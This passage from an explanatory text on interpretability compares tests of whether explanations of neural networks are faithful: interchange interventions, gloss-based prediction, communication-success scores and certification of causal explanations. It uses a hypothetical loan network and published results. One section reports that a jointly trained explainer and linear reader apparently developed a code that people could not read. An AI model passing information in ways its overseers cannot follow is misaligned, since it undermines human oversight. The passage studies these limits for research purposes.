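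In an ordinary network, researchers have to search for the right location and for a way to read the value from it. Too much freedom in this search makes the test worthless. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible mapping can match any network to any algorithm. They achieved 100 per cent success on interchange interventions using language models with random weights, which can't do the task being tested, working out which person in a sentence receives something. Restricting the mapping, for example to linear functions, avoids the problem, but then the result depends on whether the network stores information that way.

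A discrete bottleneck has an advantage here because its symbols are already separate and in known locations. But the bank still chooses the glosses, which state what each symbol means. If it could add an exception to a gloss after each failed swap, the gloss would become a list of applicants that fits every result and explains nothing. The bank therefore has to settle on the glosses before testing them on new files.

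Researchers can also train a network to pass interchange intervention tests. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) trains the network to give the output that the causal model predicts after each intervention. This can build in the right structure, but success on the swaps used in training is then weak evidence of faithfulness, so the test needs new swaps.

### Replacing the symbol with its gloss

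A related test gives the information in the gloss to a person instead of the network. If A means "steady income", someone who knows which applicants have a steady income should be able to predict the decisions.

The reader needs independent information about whether the gloss is true of each applicant, for instance from a clerk who has checked the payslips. If the bank prints "steady income" wherever the sender produced an A, the reader will predict every decision correctly even if the gloss is wrong, because the phrase is just another name for the letter.

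A reader who knows only each applicant's true income status predicts approval for the 300 steady earners and refusal for the other 700. These predictions are right for 900 of the 1,000 applicants, whereas always predicting refusal would be right for only 600. The 100 errors are more informative than the score, because they all come from one postcode and so show the bank what its gloss leaves out. The leakage measures express the same gap in bits, but the bank could not tell from them that it should look at postcodes.

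The reader should be new to the network, because someone who has already seen the sender's letters may have learned how it uses them. Dingeto's reader swap uses a second reconstructor for the same reason. The test also needs true values for the concepts. Rsbench supplies these for tasks with known reasoning shortcuts, but for most invented symbols somebody would have to write a gloss precise enough to check and then label inputs by hand. Vague glosses such as "something obscuring the lungs" are hard to test because two doctors may apply them differently.

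Some glosses can't be tested this way. If the bank glosses A as "meets our lending criteria", and the only way to find out who meets them is to see who got a loan, the reader will be right every time.

### Scoring explanations by what a reader can predict

Saliency maps have no symbols to swap, so comparing them with symbolic explanations takes a more general test. Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, treat every explanation as a message in a Lewis signalling game. A *classifier* C labels a text x. An *explainer* E sees the text and the label, and picks a few words. A *layperson* L, either a person or a simple linear model, gets only those words, in no particular order, and guesses the label. The *communication success rate* is the share of correct guesses:

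CSR = (1/N) Σ 1[C(xₙ) = L(E(xₙ, C(xₙ)))].

The layperson has to guess the classifier's prediction, even if that prediction was wrong. The same score can be used to evaluate words picked by a gradient, attention weights or a rationale model's selector.

A linear model served as the layperson and received ten words from each film review. Its success rate was 67.3 per cent when the words were chosen at random, 86.3 per cent when they were chosen by gradient times input, 92.2 per cent by erasing words one at a time and 93.1 per cent by attention weights. Success eventually fell as messages grew longer, because a layperson given the whole text mostly classifies the review independently.

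Treviso and Martins also showed people words from 200 film reviews and 200 sentence pairs. For the sentence pairs, the task was to judge how the two sentences are logically related, and the layperson saw the whole second sentence but only the words selected from the first. They included an explainer they had trained jointly with a linear layperson to maximise success.

| How the words were chosen | Film reviews: average words | People | Linear model | Sentence pairs: average words | People | Linear model |
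|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 5 | 73.5% | 84.5% | 4 | 65.8% | 72.5% |
| Erasing words | 5 | 89.3% | 94.0% | 4 | 72.5% | 73.5% |
| Attention weights | 5 | 89.3% | 93.0% | 4 | 72.0% | 76.5% |
| Lei and colleagues' rationale model | 39.4 | 79.0% | 93.5% | 15.2 | 74.5% | 76.0% |
| Explainer trained with the layperson | 2.7 | 96.8% | 98.5% | 2.8 | 58.0% | 93.5% |

The rationale model has its own classifier, so its scores are not strictly comparable with the others. On sentence pairs, a linear layperson model given no words succeeds about 74 per cent of the time in the larger test, so most of the scores there mean little.

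In the last row, fewer than three words from a film review were enough for both people and the linear model. On sentence pairs, given the same words, the linear model was right 93.5 per cent of the time and people only 58.0 per cent. The explainer and the linear model had probably developed a code that people couldn't read.

Treviso and Martins had tried to prevent this. They barred the jointly trained explainer from using very common words, and by the end of training they showed it the classifier's label only 20 per cent of the time. They also trained it to predict the classifier's internal representation, so that its choices would reflect how the classifier worked.

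A high score with human readers does not prove that an explanation is faithful, because the explainer can reveal the classifier's answer in ordinary words. If the classifier has labelled a review negative, the explainer can find the word "awful" in the review and send it, even if the classifier never used that word. The reader will then guess the label correctly. Treviso and Martins describe communication success as a criterion for how plausible an explanation is.

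Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, warn that trivial codes, such as the positional codes of rationale models, can also earn a high score. Hase and colleagues' leakage-adjusted score counts such cases separately, while Pruthi and colleagues withhold the explanations during the test. A student model learns to imitate a teacher from examples with explanations, then predicts the teacher's outputs on new texts without them. The test measures how much better this student does than one that never had explanations. An explanation that only restates the answer doesn't help, because the student already had the answers during training.

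In a comparison of seven saliency methods, attention and integrated gradients helped students most, and plain gradients and LIME helped least. But the benefit also depends on how the student uses the explanations. With 600 film reviews highlighted by people, one way of learning from the highlights raised the student's accuracy from 75.5 to 81.5 per cent, while another lowered it to 75.2.

These scores can also conflict. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compared a test in which a judge reads the explanations with one in which a student learns from them. For explanations that put saliency scores into template sentences, the two tests' results had weak or negative rank correlations. An explanation may therefore help a reader with the case it describes without helping a student with new cases.

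### Which test catches which failure

The table gives the result of each test on five versions of the loan network, each altered to show one kind of failure. Tracing the wiring catches the first two faults, which are bypasses, but misses the other three.

| Fault | Shuffled letters: decisions unchanged | Letter switched by hand: decisions changed | Letter taken from another applicant: decisions as the gloss predicts | Reader told if the gloss is true: decisions predicted | Reader told the letter: decisions predicted |
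|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver reads income from the file and ignores the letter | Catches (100%) | Catches (0%) | Catches (58%) | Misses (100%) | Misses (100%) |
| Receiver gets the postcode as well as the letter | Catches (64.5%) | Catches (85%) | Catches (89.5%) | Catches (90%) | Catches (90%) |
| Letter depends partly on postcode | Misses (52%) | Misses (100%) | Catches (90%) | Catches (90%) | Misses (100%) |
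| Bank has also swapped the two glosses | Misses (52%) | Misses (100%) | Catches (10%) | Catches (10%) | Misses (100%) |
| Letter reports a finished decision, with the gloss "meets our criteria" | Misses (52%) | Misses (100%) | Misses (100%) | Misses (100%) | Misses (100%) |

The last column shows communication success. Four of the five faulty networks score perfectly on it because a reader can work out the decision from the letter, whether or not the letter caused the decision and whatever the letter means.

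Interchange interventions detect the most faults, since a swap fails if either the sender or the receiver departs from the bank's explanation. However, they can't identify the cause. A score of about 90 per cent could come from a bypass or from leakage, and the bank would need the wiring or shuffling test to find out which.

No test in the table detects a letter that only encodes a decision already made, because the bank's statement is true: the network approved the loan because the letter meant "approve". Such a letter adds no information for someone who already knows the decision, so H(M|Y) is zero. A zero value is only a warning sign, since a network that bases its decisions entirely on income, and accurately reports income, also has one letter per decision. To tell the two apart, someone has to examine the sender, for example by changing the postcode in a file and seeing whether the letter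 changes.

### Scores that cannot settle the matter

Accuracy is the most common evidence that a network works as intended, but two networks can give the same answers for different reasons. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 60,000 images of three coloured digits, in which each digit's colour corresponded to how large a number it was. The networks made no errors on held-out images. The researchers then edited one digit at a time, so that shape and colour could disagree. The networks' answers differed from those based on shape in 26 per cent of the edits, as often as the answers from a rule that used only colour would. Perfect accuracy on the original images would therefore have supported labelling the networks' internal symbols as either "shape" or "colour". Khanzadeh and colleagues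 also prove that no number of additional images of the original kind would help, because those images never include the combinations of shape and colour needed to tell the two explanations apart.

Human approval is no better as evidence, because people judge whether an explanation makes sense without seeing the computation. In Hase and colleagues' experiment, participants rated explanations higher when they revealed the answer. A loan officer would probably approve of "steady income" in all 400 cases where the bank gives it as the reason, unless the officer checked the payslips.

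A reconstruction score measures whether a description preserves information, but false descriptions can also preserve information, as they did in the natural language autoencoders. The description may also preserve information that the network never uses, an objection that Madsen and colleagues also make to probes. Mack and colleagues report that, in earlier research, different *sparse autoencoders*, which describe a network's activations as sums of a few features, could score similarly on probing benchmarks but behave differently under intervention.

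In a more extreme case, Liu studied networks that had learned to balance a pole on a cart. Liu kept a compressed log from which one could rebuild every recorded step exactly, but one could not tell from it why the network moved the cart left or right. Liu also summarised the networks' behaviour as rules such as "in this range of positions and speeds, push left". Two networks shared 77 rule conditions, with the same action for each, so anyone reading both sets of rules would have expected similar behaviour. Yet on 10,000 new states, they chose the same action only 51.4 per cent of the time, about as often as expected by chance. Each rule covered a wide range of states, and the networks could behave quite differently within it.

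### Why passing every test is not proof

Tests cover a finite number of cases, so a gloss can pass them all and still fail on others. If a gloss fails for 1 per cent of swaps, 300 randomly chosen swaps will still all come out as it predicts about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This calculation holds only for swaps of the same kind as those tested. If none of the bank's test files came from the favoured postcode, every test would pass, however many files the bank used.

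Choosing the cases deliberately is more efficient. Khanzadeh and colleagues start with candidate explanations that all fit the data. They find an intervention for which the candidates predict different results, carry it out, and discard every candidate that predicted the wrong result. They repeat this until no allowed intervention within a set resource limit separates the remaining candidates. For the bank, the candidates might be "approves steady earners" and "approves steady earners and people from the favoured postcode". Changing an applicant's postcode would separate them in one step. Bouchacourt and Baroni's random-noise images similarly separated two readings of a symbol.

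If the true explanation is on the list, the procedure guarantees that every surviving candidate correctly predicts the results of all allowed interventions, including untested ones. On the coloured digits, it needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image. Khanzadeh and colleagues checked the resulting certificates against every allowed intervention, and the certificates held whenever the true explanation was on the list.

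The guarantee no longer holds if the true explanation is not among the candidates. The procedure sometimes reveals this by eliminating every candidate. But when a network bypassed a unit that all the candidates relied on, the procedure could still issue a certificate, with no sign that it was void. Khanzadeh and colleagues tried twenty extra random interventions on each of these cases, which refuted 69 per cent of the certificates.
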